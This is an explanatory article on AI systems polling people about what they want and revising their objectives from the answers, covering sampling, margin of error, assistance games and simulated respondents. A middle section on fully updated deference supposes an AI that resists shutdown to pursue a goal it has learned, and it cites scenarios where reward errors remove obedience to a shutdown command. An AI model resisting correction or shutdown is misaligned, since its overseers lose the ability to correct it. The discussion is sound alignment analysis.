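# Opinion polling by AI systems and the legitimacy of the preference data they collect

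## What it means for an AI system to poll people

Opinion polling by AI systems means asking people what they want an AI system to do, then changing the system's objective based on their answers. Sometimes the company behind the system asks the questions, and sometimes a language model does part of the asking. A poll, or survey, is a set of questions put to some members of a population to learn about all of them. An objective is whatever developers build or train a system to pursue. It can be a number that training increases, called a reward, or a set of written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The recorded answers, whether choices, rankings or ratings, are called preference data.

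Political pollsters have long worked on much the same problem. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, date polling by random sample to the early 1930s and call its premise the "microcosm hypothesis", which holds that a small representative sample can stand for everyone within a margin of error. AI developers rely on the same premise when they ask a thousand people how a product should treat all its users. Developers can also act on the results themselves by changing the product, whereas pollsters leave that to politicians.

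### One question, taken round the loop

An AI system polls people in five steps: it chooses whom to ask, asks them, combines the answers, revises the objective, and acts. For example, suppose a user asks an assistant for a grapefruit marmalade recipe. She mentioned earlier that she takes a cholesterol drug, and grapefruit can raise the blood levels of some of these drugs. She has not asked about this, so the assistant has to decide whether to bring it up.

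The developer decides to find out what people would want. It could ask its current users, all adults in the countries where it sells the product, or people who take medicine every day, and these groups may well disagree. Suppose it asks 10,000 users, "If you mention a medicine, should the assistant warn you about dangers you did not ask about?" A thousand reply, and 530 of them say yes.

The developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's answers into one result. Here a simple majority rule gives a yes, while a two-thirds requirement gives a no. The developer could also avoid a single result by letting each user switch the warnings on or off. Revising the objective takes even more judgment, because a yes doesn't settle how serious a danger has to be before the assistant mentions it. Staff might add a sentence to the written rules ("mention serious drug interactions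 once, briefly"), or engineers might raise the reward for replies that contain such a warning. Once the assistant starts giving warnings, some users are glad of them, some find them tiresome and leave, and some come to expect them, so the next poll reaches a slightly different set of people with slightly different opinions.

Meta runs something close to this loop on Facebook. Every day the platform picks some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) explains that engineers weight the answers to correct for who saw the question and who ignored it, reduce the five-point scale to two values, and train a small model to predict whether a given viewer would be satisfied with a given video. The prediction then moves videos up or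 down in the ranking, and engineers decide how much it counts. Precision, the share of predicted matches that were actual matches, rose from 48.3% under the older rules of thumb to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings went up by 5.4%. These are Meta's own figures, and the company counts engagement and retention among the successes.

### Clicks, ratings, votes and experts

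A developer could infer what people want from their behavior instead of asking them. Behavioral data is more plentiful than questionnaire replies but less direct, so *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) aims to combine the two, using clicks, likes and skips as the behavioral data. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether asking adds anything, using data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that had asked members to predict how they would rate films they had not seen. For 551 of those forecasts, the member rated the film at least a day later. The forecasts correlated 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. People evidently know things about their own taste that their recorded behavior does not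 show.

The advantage of asking has limits. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between trained recommenders and the members themselves in ranking a member's films, and the recommenders did as well or better on old films with many ratings. Members also ignored 98.8% of 3.0 million prompts. Film forecasts are an easy case because they can be checked against a later rating. In the grapefruit case, by contrast, the behavioral record may show that users close the window after a warning, but they could do so because they got what they needed or because they resented the lecture.

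Ratings of single replies look more like polling, since people do give an answer. Developers collect them in bulk to train reward models, which are programs that score a reply by how much people would like it. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that these models learn from millions of human judgments and can pick up unintended biases, such as sycophancy. A rater who prefers the marmalade reply with the warning may care about the warning or may just find the reply better written, whereas a poll asks her the general question directly. Meta's survey is a borderline case because its question concerns one video, but the random selection and weighting are meant to make the answers represent all viewers.

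*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of judgment from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four replies to a prompt, then rated general criteria for a good reply from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own. One prompt came from an imaginary manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants supported criteria such as warning about the legal penalties, objecting clearly on moral grounds, and keeping a neutral tone that does not scold. In a follow-up with new replies, individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria agreed with the crowd's averaged ranking about 75% of the time. Some of the mismatches arise because people disagree with one another, but a developer still cannot treat a preference for certain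 replies as a mandate for a rule.

A poll differs from a vote in that nobody has to act on the result. In a vote, everyone eligible may take part, the counting rule is set in advance, and those in charge must accept the outcome. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked the public for input on its Model Spec, then adopted some of the changes that the answers suggested, postponed others and rejected others. Revel and Pénigaud think that AI-collected judgments should stay advisory, guiding a group that is still deciding. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), however, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues place surveys at "consultation", the fourth of eight rungs on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, and argue that consultation alone is not enough.

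Finally, experts are asked for what they know. A pharmacologist can say how often combining grapefruit with a particular drug causes harm. Most users lack that knowledge, but it gives her no special insight into whether strangers want to hear about the risk unprompted. A developer that confuses questions of fact with questions of preference will poll people on facts or defer to specialists on what users want.

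### How much of the work the machine does

"An AI system polls people" can describe very different arrangements, and the useful way to sort them is by who makes the decisions.

At the first level of machine involvement, a company surveys people and its staff edit the rules. The model plays no part in asking the questions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a project broadly of this type, in which Anthropic brought public input into training. The part of OpenAI's project in which a researcher read the answers and drafted changes by hand also broadly fits.

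In the second degree, a model interviews people or analyzes what they said, while humans control the purpose and the outcome. Anthropic has used its Claude-powered interviewer with almost 81,000 people; researchers set the goals, finalize the interview guide and check the findings. OpenAI also tried having a reasoning model look for disagreements between the public and the Model Spec, then propose and test amendments, which staff reviewed. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers drew a similar boundary, saying that humans should keep control of the survey's purpose, the seed questions, the weighting, the interpretation and the final coding of answers. Meta's loop also belongs in this degree because engineers wrote the question and decided what the answers could change, even though no employee needs to read the answers its ranking model learns from.

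In the third degree, the system itself decides when to ask, whom to ask and what to change about its own objective. All the documented cases are of the first two degrees. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest to an exception on the asking side, a system that formed hypotheses about visual memory, calculated how many participants it needed and wrote the code to recruit them on Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants. Several of the researchers work for the firm that owns the system. They launched the study by hand for 288 people, although one more command would have let the system do it. Running the software cost about $114 per project, compared with about $4,500 in payments to participants.

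A looser trial, described in AI Digest's *Research Robots*, went worse. A group of off-the-shelf models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, recruited 39 people for an experiment but accidentally left out the experimental condition. These models date from 2025, so the mistake is weak evidence about what current models would do. Neither trial tested the other half of the third degree, because the systems studied people without revising their own objectives.

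### The pollster's vocabulary

The population is everyone the pollster wants to learn about. For an AI system, the natural choice is the affected people, meaning everyone whose life the system's behavior changes, whether or not they use it. They include the marmalade maker's husband, who takes the same drug and eats the same marmalade.

To reach a population, a pollster needs a sampling frame, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023) defines as the list of units from which the sample comes. SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)*, a survey of US adults for the Pew Research Center, used the Postal Service's file of delivery addresses as its frame. An AI developer has a list of account holders, which leaves out people without accounts.

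In a random sample, people are selected by chance, and everyone on the sampling frame has a known probability of selection. In a quota sample, the pollster fills preset numbers (so many women, so many people over 60) with whoever is available. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for money. Many current polls start with such volunteers and, as *All polls are models now* (2026) recounts, use statistical models to make them resemble the population. According to the Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *A better mousetrap*, prior research found opt-in samples about half as accurate as random ones. The theory of random sampling justifies generalizing from a random sample to the population, but generalizing from volunteers depends on the researcher's beliefs about what the sample should look like.

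Even a random sample suffers from non-response, the failure of selected people to answer. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 87% of the panel members it selected for a survey last May and June took part. The rate was 3% when also counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out.

Weighting is the usual remedy. Suppose people over 60 make up 30% of the assistant's users but only 100 of the 1,000 who replied. If 80 of those 100 want warnings, along with 450 of the 900 younger respondents, the raw result is 53%. Counting each older answer three times and each younger one about 0.78 times restores the true age mix and raises the result to 59%. Pollsters weight by many traits at once; Pew Research Center (2026) lists phone type by age and the 2024 presidential vote among those for its annual reference survey. But weighting by age cannot help if, at every age,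 people who worry about their health are the ones who answer.

That leaves chance. The margin of error is, in the words of Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, the "wiggle room" within which the true answer probably falls. For a simple random sample, at the customary 95% level of confidence, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the estimate that takes in 95% of random samples. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, which is the value that ABC News uses in its published standards. With 1,000 respondents it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or about 3.1 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many people. The raw 53% in favor of warnings could therefore reflect a true figure anywhere from about 50% to 56%.

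Weighting widens the margin, because a few people's answers then count for more. In the example, the 1,000 weighted answers carry about as much information as 690 unweighted ones, and the margin grows to roughly 3.7 points. Smaller groups fare worse. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives figures that run 30 to 40 percent above the simple formula:

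| Group | Respondents | Simple formula (points) | Pew's reported margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5,511 | ±1.3 | ±1.8 |
| Hispanic adults | 880 | ±3.3 | ±4.7 |
| Black adults | 554 | ±4.2 | ±5.5 |
| Asian adults | 230 | ±6.5 | ±8.5 |

The margin of error covers only chance error. It leaves out errors from bad wording, question order, people missing from the sampling frame and people who never reply. Nonresponse can cause far more error than the other sources. Of the 10,000 users the developer invited, 9,000 did not reply, so true support for warnings could be anywhere from 5.3%, if all of them oppose warnings, to 95.3%, if all of them want warnings. Both extremes are implausible, but only assumptions about the users who did not reply rule them out. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* proposes that pollsters publish a "total margin of error" that includes this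 uncertainty.

Election polls give some idea of how large polling errors usually are because, unlike polls about an AI's behavior, they can be checked against a later vote. *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026) cites an analysis of election polls from 1998 to 2014 in which total error was about twice what the reported margins implied, though it cautions against applying that multiple to other surveys.

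Whether such a poll should change an AI's objective depends not only on sample size but also on who is asked and who is missing from the list, whether answers record what people want or something they made up because they were asked, how thousands of answers are combined into one rule, and whether the AI system or the respondents could distort the result. Even if the poll is sound in all these respects, there is still the question of what authority it has over people who were never asked or who said no.

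## Whether an AI should ask people what they want

The argument for asking has five premises:

1. The system's behavior affects people.
2. The system, or the company behind it, is uncertain what those people want.
3. Asking them reduces that uncertainty better than the alternatives do.
4. The system or the company can collect the answers without corrupting them.
5. The answers have a claim on the system, so it ought to act on them.

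If all five hold, the system should ask people what they want and revise its objective in response. The first is hard to dispute. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) cites a study in which the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13% depending on their programming, which affects everyone who lives with the pollution, not only the passengers. Clean collection depends on how honest the askers and answerers are, and whether a system ought to heed the answers is a question about political authority. Uncertainty about what people want and the merits of asking them come before both issues, because without them nobody would have a reason to run a poll.

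### Why an unsure machine has a reason to ask

Most training methods give a system an objective and reward progress toward it. Such a system gains nothing by asking whether the objective is right. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an alternative that researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive exactly the same reward:

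R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates those probabilities as it observes the human's actions.

If the robot guesses θ wrongly, it loses as much as the person does. The robot therefore has a reason to find out what θ is, and the person has a reason to teach it, so no one has to program the robot separately to ask. In the paper's example, a robot learning to make coffee might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for. For the assistant with the marmalade recipe, θ would include how much the user minds unrequested warnings.

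Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, explains the logic in *Human Compatible* (2019) with an assistant deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel. Given what the assistant knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant proposes the booking and waits, there is a 60% chance that its value to her is positive, in which case she approves it and it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses, and the result is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

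The same group proved a more general result. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave a robot three options: carry out a plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the human stop it. Let U be the plan's value to her and π(U) the probability that she lets it go ahead. The advantage of waiting for her decision is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. In the hotel case, Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. If she approves good plans and refuses bad ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. Her refusal helps because it carries information about U. If she refused at random, the robot would do no better by waiting than by following its own best guess.

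So the case for deferring needs a competent human as well as an unsure robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The term π′ measures how much her probability of approving the plan rises as the plan gets better for her, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. Waiting is more valuable when the robot is less sure and when her decisions closely follow her interests. It is less valuable when the robot has strong grounds for its own choice and she is likely to overrule it.

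A robot with no idea what its customers want is of little use to them, so a designer cannot simply maximize its uncertainty to make it defer. In a model where the designer knows the spread of customers' wants, for example from market research, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and help less, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. The model suggests that a poll of the population can supply the robot's starting probabilities, and a question to the individual user can then refine them.

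The theory fits polling imperfectly, though, because it assumes one person who knows what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still defines the game that way. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the game to many people whose wants may differ widely. The impossibility theorems of voting theory then apply, and people may gain by misleading the robot about their preferences.

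### What happens when the machine stops doubting

The robot gains less from waiting as its uncertainty shrinks, and gains nothing once it is certain. Critics consider this a serious flaw. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, works through a case with three possible goals, each equally likely to be the right one. The AI starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the first was wrong. The two remaining goals are then equally likely, and no single outcome does well on both.

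Suppose a compromise would score 50 whichever goal is right, while the humans would score 70 on their actual goal if left to themselves. The AI then does better by shutting down than by pursuing the compromise. But it could also resist the shutdown, study the humans until it knows which goal is right, and pursue that goal itself. If it is more capable than they are, it might score 95, so an AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist from the start.

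Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The AI asks which color they like, hears "red", and makes red paperclips. It asked an honest question and understood the answer, but it had considered only goals that involve paperclips, and no answer about color can fix that mistake.

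The natural reply is that a machine that has learned what people really want no longer needs correcting, so nobody loses anything when it stops deferring. This works if the true goal was among the possibilities the machine considered and it learned properly from the evidence. Russell, responding to the criticism in Astral Codex Ten, argued that a method for learning human values is progress over writing them down by hand. He compared it to writing an algorithm for square roots when the alternative is guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. He also argued that the machine would still let people switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute behind the objection, agreed that learning values was progress, but answered that people would have no way to stop a machine whose learning rule settled on the wrong goal.

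The dispute is therefore about how far anyone can trust the learning rule. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios in which an error in the programmed reward function removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He recommends designs whose obedience depends on fewer assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), a more basic assumption is also wrong. The robot is uncertain which utility function, or consistent scoring of outcomes, describes a person's wants, but it assumes that one does. What it has learned may also stop applying once its actions change her surroundings.

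Polls run by companies avoid part of this problem, because the company is the one uncertain about what people want, and the model need not be playing an assistance game. But a company can also become too sure. If its questionnaire offers three kinds of drug warning and users would rather have none, a clear majority for one of the three makes the company more confident in a mistake. Uncertainty is a good reason to start asking people what they want, but to stay correctable, a system also needs open-ended questions, repeated polls, and an off switch that works regardless of the system's estimate of what people want.

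### What a poll is worth

Polls take money and attention, so a developer needs a rough idea of how much it gains from one. Suppose it has to choose between settings A and B and thinks A is right with probability 0.6. A setting that matches what users want is worth 10, and one that doesn't is worth −10. Choosing A without a poll has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

Now suppose a poll identifies the right setting 80% of the time, whichever setting is right. Following the poll is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than choosing without it. The developer should run the poll if it costs less than 4.

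A poll that is right only 60% of the time adds nothing. When it favors A, the developer does what it would have done anyway. When it favors B, switching to B gains nothing on average, because A and B are equally likely to be right. The probability that B is right and the poll is correct is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the probability that A is right and the poll is mistaken is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With these payoffs, a poll that is right with probability q is worth 20 × (q − 0.6) when q is above 0.6, and nothing when q is between 0.5 and 0.6.

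How accurate a poll must be to be useful depends on what the developer already knows. If the developer were 80% sure of A, the 80% poll would also be worthless, and if it had no idea, even the 60% poll would add 2. A weak poll does harm only when the developer has promised to follow it. Following a poll that is right 55% of the time earns the developer 1, half of what its own judgment would have earned.

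The reliability figure has to account for every source of error, not only chance, so a very large poll can still fall below the threshold.

The 0.6 could also mean that the developer already knows 60% of users want A and 40% want B. Another poll of the population would then add nothing, and giving everyone A would earn an average of 2 per user. Asking each user which setting she wants would earn an average of 6 if the answers are right 80% of the time. Much of the benefit of asking may therefore come from individual settings, although the questions interrupt people, who may ignore them, as MovieLens members usually did.

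### Watching people instead

The obvious alternative to asking people what they want is to observe their behavior, because they produce so much of it. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that observation can mislead a robot even when the person acts sensibly. In their example, a person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

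Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. Acting for herself, she makes two paperclips. A robot that started with no idea of θ concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she made one of each item instead, she would lose 0.04 on her own work, but a robot that took this as a sign of near indifference would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making two paperclips is most efficient for her own work, but it shows the robot only which item she prefers, not how slight the preference is. Telling the robot "I hardly mind" would be better still than making one of each.

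Real behavior is harder to interpret than this. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would go fast, while one that gave her a questionnaire would save energy. Either result has some claim to reflect her true view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future. The annual rates ranged from −6%, which values later gains above present ones, to infinity, which gives the future no value. Some of the spread reflects what people were weighing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from how the rates were measured. A blogger at Astral Codex Ten raises the same problem when he asks whether a day spent writing and rewriting an article while frowning at the keyboard reveals a preference for doing so.

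Watching what people do is sometimes more informative than asking them what they want. People can report a standard they would like to meet but usually don't, and an assistant that holds them to it may annoy them. Their behavior is better evidence of what they will tolerate. Asking has its clearest advantage when the question is how a system ought to treat people, especially if the system has not yet behaved that way, because there is no behavior to watch.

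### Asking a simulation

A developer could also survey a language model. The model receives details about a person, such as her age, income and county, and answers the questions as she might. Researchers call this a simulated respondent or synthetic participant, and they use it openly, unlike the programs that pass for people in paid surveys.

In *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, Wu, Han and Ren (2025) polled simulated residents about a proposed 100-megawatt data center. They used census figures to generate 1,000 residents for each of two counties, Taylor County in Texas and Loudoun County in Virginia, gave each resident a profile of the county and the project, and asked 13 questions. With GPT-5 playing the residents, support was 43.6% in Taylor County and 9.7% in Loudoun County, which already has the world's largest concentration of data centers. A full run with three models cost $36.20.

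The results depended heavily on the model. About 20% of the Taylor County residents simulated by GPT-5 saw the project's economic effects as positive, compared with 91% of those simulated by Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Forty percent of GPT-5's residents expressed distrust in the government's ability to regulate the project, as did 32% of those simulated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost none of Qwen-Max's. The county and the questionnaire were the same each time, and the gaps are far larger than sampling error, so they must come from the models.

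Wu and colleagues compared their results with a national Heatmap News poll of voters, in which 44% would welcome a data center nearby and 42% would oppose one. They say that a direct numerical comparison would be inappropriate. Heatmap surveyed the whole country and offered no neutral option, whereas 54.2% of the simulated Taylor County residents chose "neutral". They report that both groups mentioned the same themes, with tax revenue among the main benefits and water and electricity among the main worries. This is weak evidence that the simulated answers reflect human opinion, because the project profile had already told the simulated residents about the center's energy use and its environmental and economic effects. The study therefore does not report how often simulated answers match human ones.

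*Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, compared survey answers from 600 people in the United States and Egypt with those of simulated counterparts. The survey asked whether people approved of various policies meant to influence their behavior. The 18 simulated datasets were made with three models and three levels of detail in the instructions. The simulations reproduced the overall pattern of approval, but their accuracy varied from policy to policy, and they predicted individuals' answers poorly. They were also considerably less accurate for Egypt. The results depended notably on the choice of model but little on the amount of detail in the instructions.

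Given these results, a developer could use a simulation to get a fair first guess at which of ten possible warnings people will dislike most. It should not use one to set an individual's preferences or to stand in for people who are barely represented in the training data. The thesis also reviews earlier work in which simulated answers clustered too tightly around the average and leaned toward political moderation, errors that would hide the minorities a poll is supposed to find.

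The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but checking this still requires answers from real people. Wu and colleagues describe a calibration step that compares simulated results with a small human survey, measures the typical gap, and uses it to put a margin around later simulated results. They left this step out for lack of money. A developer that included it would still be polling people, though fewer of them.

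Mazeika and colleagues (2025) propose going further. Revel and Pénigaud describe their proposal as simulating a citizens' assembly and using its conclusions to align powerful AI systems with human values. In a real citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and argue before they make recommendations. This resembles the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative poll, in which a representative group is surveyed before and after learning about an issue and discussing it.

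Even with real participants, a deliberative poll only estimates what the public would think if it had the same chance to learn and discuss. A simulated assembly also has to estimate what those participants would have said, and errors in simulating each member can grow as the simulated members respond to one another. Revel and Pénigaud also describe a less drastic method, in which people state their views in their own words and a model predicts how they would rate statements they have not seen. People answer fewer questions but stay in the process, and a developer can check the predictions by asking some of the participants. Even if the predictions were perfect, it would still be unclear whether they could have the same authority as people's own answers.

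Some writers would not use people's present opinions at all. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" would have a superintelligent AI work out what people would want if they were as smart as it is. Baum doubts that more reflection reliably improves people's values. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Most people would think his views were better before he reflected. Before the AI could produce any answer, a designer would also have to decide whether people are imagined reflecting alone or in a group, and for how long.

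The premise that asking works better than the alternatives therefore holds, with qualifications. Behavioral data and simulations are cheaper, and both can help a developer decide where to look. But the developer can't confirm that either one reflects what people want without some form of asking.

### The choices a designer cannot hand over

Even a good poll does not relieve its designer of ethical decisions. Baum argues that anyone who wants an AI to follow society's views must first make three choices:

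- standing, or whose views count
- measurement, or how to find out what those views are
- aggregation, or how to combine them into one view that can guide the system

In the marmalade case, these choices are whether the husband counts, whether the developer asks people or watches them close the window, and whether a simple majority is enough. Different choices can produce opposite rules from the same population.

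An AI system left to decide whose views count would need a procedure for deciding, and that procedure would already count some people's views and not others'. Baum compares this to the extension of the vote to women, which in the United States and elsewhere first happened when men voted for it. Declining to choose can also favor some people's views. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, so Microsoft had in effect chosen an aggregation rule that gave more weight to people who wrote more often. As a result, a persistent few could teach Tay obscenities that many others did not want.

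Baum considers three reasons a designer might have for following society's views. The first is fairness, since people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This reason holds in a weaker form, because polling can reduce how much designers impose their own views but cannot eliminate it. The second is a wish to avoid doing ethics, and he thinks this reason fails. The third is that crowds may reach better answers than individuals, but judging which answers are better requires a standard other than the crowd's opinion.

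His alternative is a "predetermined" ethical view, such as maximizing the welfare of all sentient beings, which designers choose before they look at anyone's opinions. He points out that this raises similar questions, including whether to count future generations. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a poll makes a developer neutral, but not the more modest claim that a developer who asks people will know more than one who does not. A developer can also publish its three choices so that people who dislike the result can see which one to dispute.

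A different objection is that some limits on an AI should not depend on what people want. The imaginary manager described earlier asked an assistant how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Even if 70% of users favored helping him, the women he turned away would have just as much reason to object. Baum quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences", and adds that robots that learned only from human wishes could perpetuate the abuse of farm animals. According to *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of his later paper from GCRI, the institute he works with, the risk that someone will manipulate society's values is another reason to consider other foundations for AI ethics.

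Supporters of polling can reply that polls should only set defaults, meaning what a system does until the user changes it. A poll could then decide whether the assistant mentions grapefruit unprompted, but not whether it helps the manager hide discrimination. This answers much of the objection, because users who disagree with the majority can still switch the setting. It also fits the earlier arithmetic, in which most of the gain came from asking each user separately.

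Defaults can be harmful, however. Many people never change them, which is why making organ donation the default raises the number of donors. Defaults can also affect people who have no access to the settings. Baum's self-driving cars need a default speed for passengers who do not pick one, and a fast default pollutes the air for people who never ride in them. Polls on defaults are safest where the consequences fall on the person who can change the setting, and a designer has to judge which cases those are. Even a drug warning can affect someone who does not control it. If the marmalade maker turns hers off, her husband, who takes the same drug and eats from the same jar, loses the warning too, and he has no setting of his own.

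## Whose answers are collected

The marmalade maker's husband has no account with the developer, so no poll of its users could have reached him. Whether that counts against the poll depends on whether the developer had an obligation to ask him. Political philosophers have a similar disagreement about who should have a vote, mostly between two principles.

### Affected by a decision, or subject to it

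The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that it appeals because having a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives lets people manage risks together instead of facing forces they can hardly control. The husband clearly qualifies, since he could become ill if the assistant doesn't mention grapefruit.

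It is much harder to tell who is unaffected, because that depends on the outcome, which depends on who takes part. Suppose a developer asks its current users whether to spend money on making the assistant fluent in Swahili, and they say no. Nothing changes for Swahili speakers, so they seem unaffected and the developer seems right to have left them out. But if it had asked them too, the answer might have been yes, and the decision would have affected them a great deal. The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), concluded from this kind of circularity that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Since almost anything could end up on the agenda, the principle would cover nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question.

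*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but objects that it defeats the principle's purpose, which was to settle who should decide together. The paper also notes that the principle can exclude people. Users who take no medicine have little claim to a say on drug warnings, yet in an ordinary sample of users they could easily outnumber those who take it.

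It is also not obvious that everyone with a claim should count equally. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö distinguishes between giving all affected people an equal chance to take part and giving each person influence in proportion to their stake. He thinks proportional influence fits better if democracy is a way of adding up interests. A developer that agreed would give more weight to answers from people on cholesterol drugs. But it would first have to measure the stakes, and respondents would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

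The rival principle gives a say only to people who are subject to a decision, meaning those it binds. It suits laws, which courts and police enforce, though Goodin points out that a country's laws can bind even foreigners who had no part in making them. The principle fits AI systems less well, because a developer's written rules bind the model and not the people who deal with it. The closest equivalent to a person bound by a law is someone who has to live with what the system does. A job applicant is in that position when an employer uses AI to screen applications, because she is not a user and can't switch the screening off. The marmalade maker is less subject to her assistant, because she can stop using it whenever she likes.

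### Non-users, children, future people and people abroad

The all-affected principle includes both the husband and the job applicant. The rival principle includes the applicant but probably excludes the husband, whose only connection with the assistant is through his wife's cooking. Neither principle supports the usual practice of asking only account holders.

Children qualify under both. A child whose school uses an AI tutor has no more choice about it than the applicant has about the screening. But Saunders argues in *Defining the demos* that democratic procedures are about people's agency, so only agents can take part, and that not everyone with interests is an agent. This is a good reason not to let seven-year-olds vote on the tutor's rules, but a weaker reason not to poll them at all, because a poll also collects evidence, and a child can report that the tutor made her feel stupid.

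Future people are harder to include. Today's systems may well affect them, but nobody can ask them what they want, and anyone who answers on their behalf is guessing. The rival principle leaves them out because nothing binds them yet. Saunders offers another way to protect them, which is to limit what a group may do instead of enlarging the group. Individuals may run their own lives as long as they don't injure others, and he suggests similar restrictions on what a group can decide. Such limits are more practical than polling for protecting people who don't exist yet.

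People in countries where the product is not sold are neither users nor subject to its rules. Its behavior can still affect them, for example if someone elsewhere uses it to write scam messages in their language. Unlike future people, they can answer an ordinary national survey. The main obstacles are the survey's cost and the lack of any commercial reason to pay it.

For polls, the all-affected principle is the better guide, even if Goodin's version would make elections unmanageable. A poll gives nobody a binding vote, so including someone with a weak claim does little harm, while leaving out people with a strong claim loses information. A poll also doesn't have to reach everyone. The formula for the margin of error includes the number of respondents but not the size of the population, so a random sample of 1,000 people is as precise for the world's adults as for those of one large city.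 This depends on random selection, which is difficult to achieve, and the best-known failure in polling shows what can happen without it.

### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, had correctly predicted every presidential election from 1916 to 1932 by mailing postcard ballots and counting those returned. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registrations. History Matters' *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* reproduces the final count, which gave 57% to the Republican challenger, Alf Landon, and 43% to President Franklin Roosevelt. The editors stressed that the figures were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". Roosevelt then won 62.5% of the two-party vote, and the magazine went out of business two years later.

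George Gallup, who had just started his own polling organization, blamed the list. He argued that during the Depression, people with telephones and cars were richer than average and more likely to vote Republican. His forecasts gave him authority on the subject, and his explanation went into the textbooks. According to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*, he called the winner correctly with 50,000 respondents and predicted the *Digest*'s own figure to within about a point with only 3,000.

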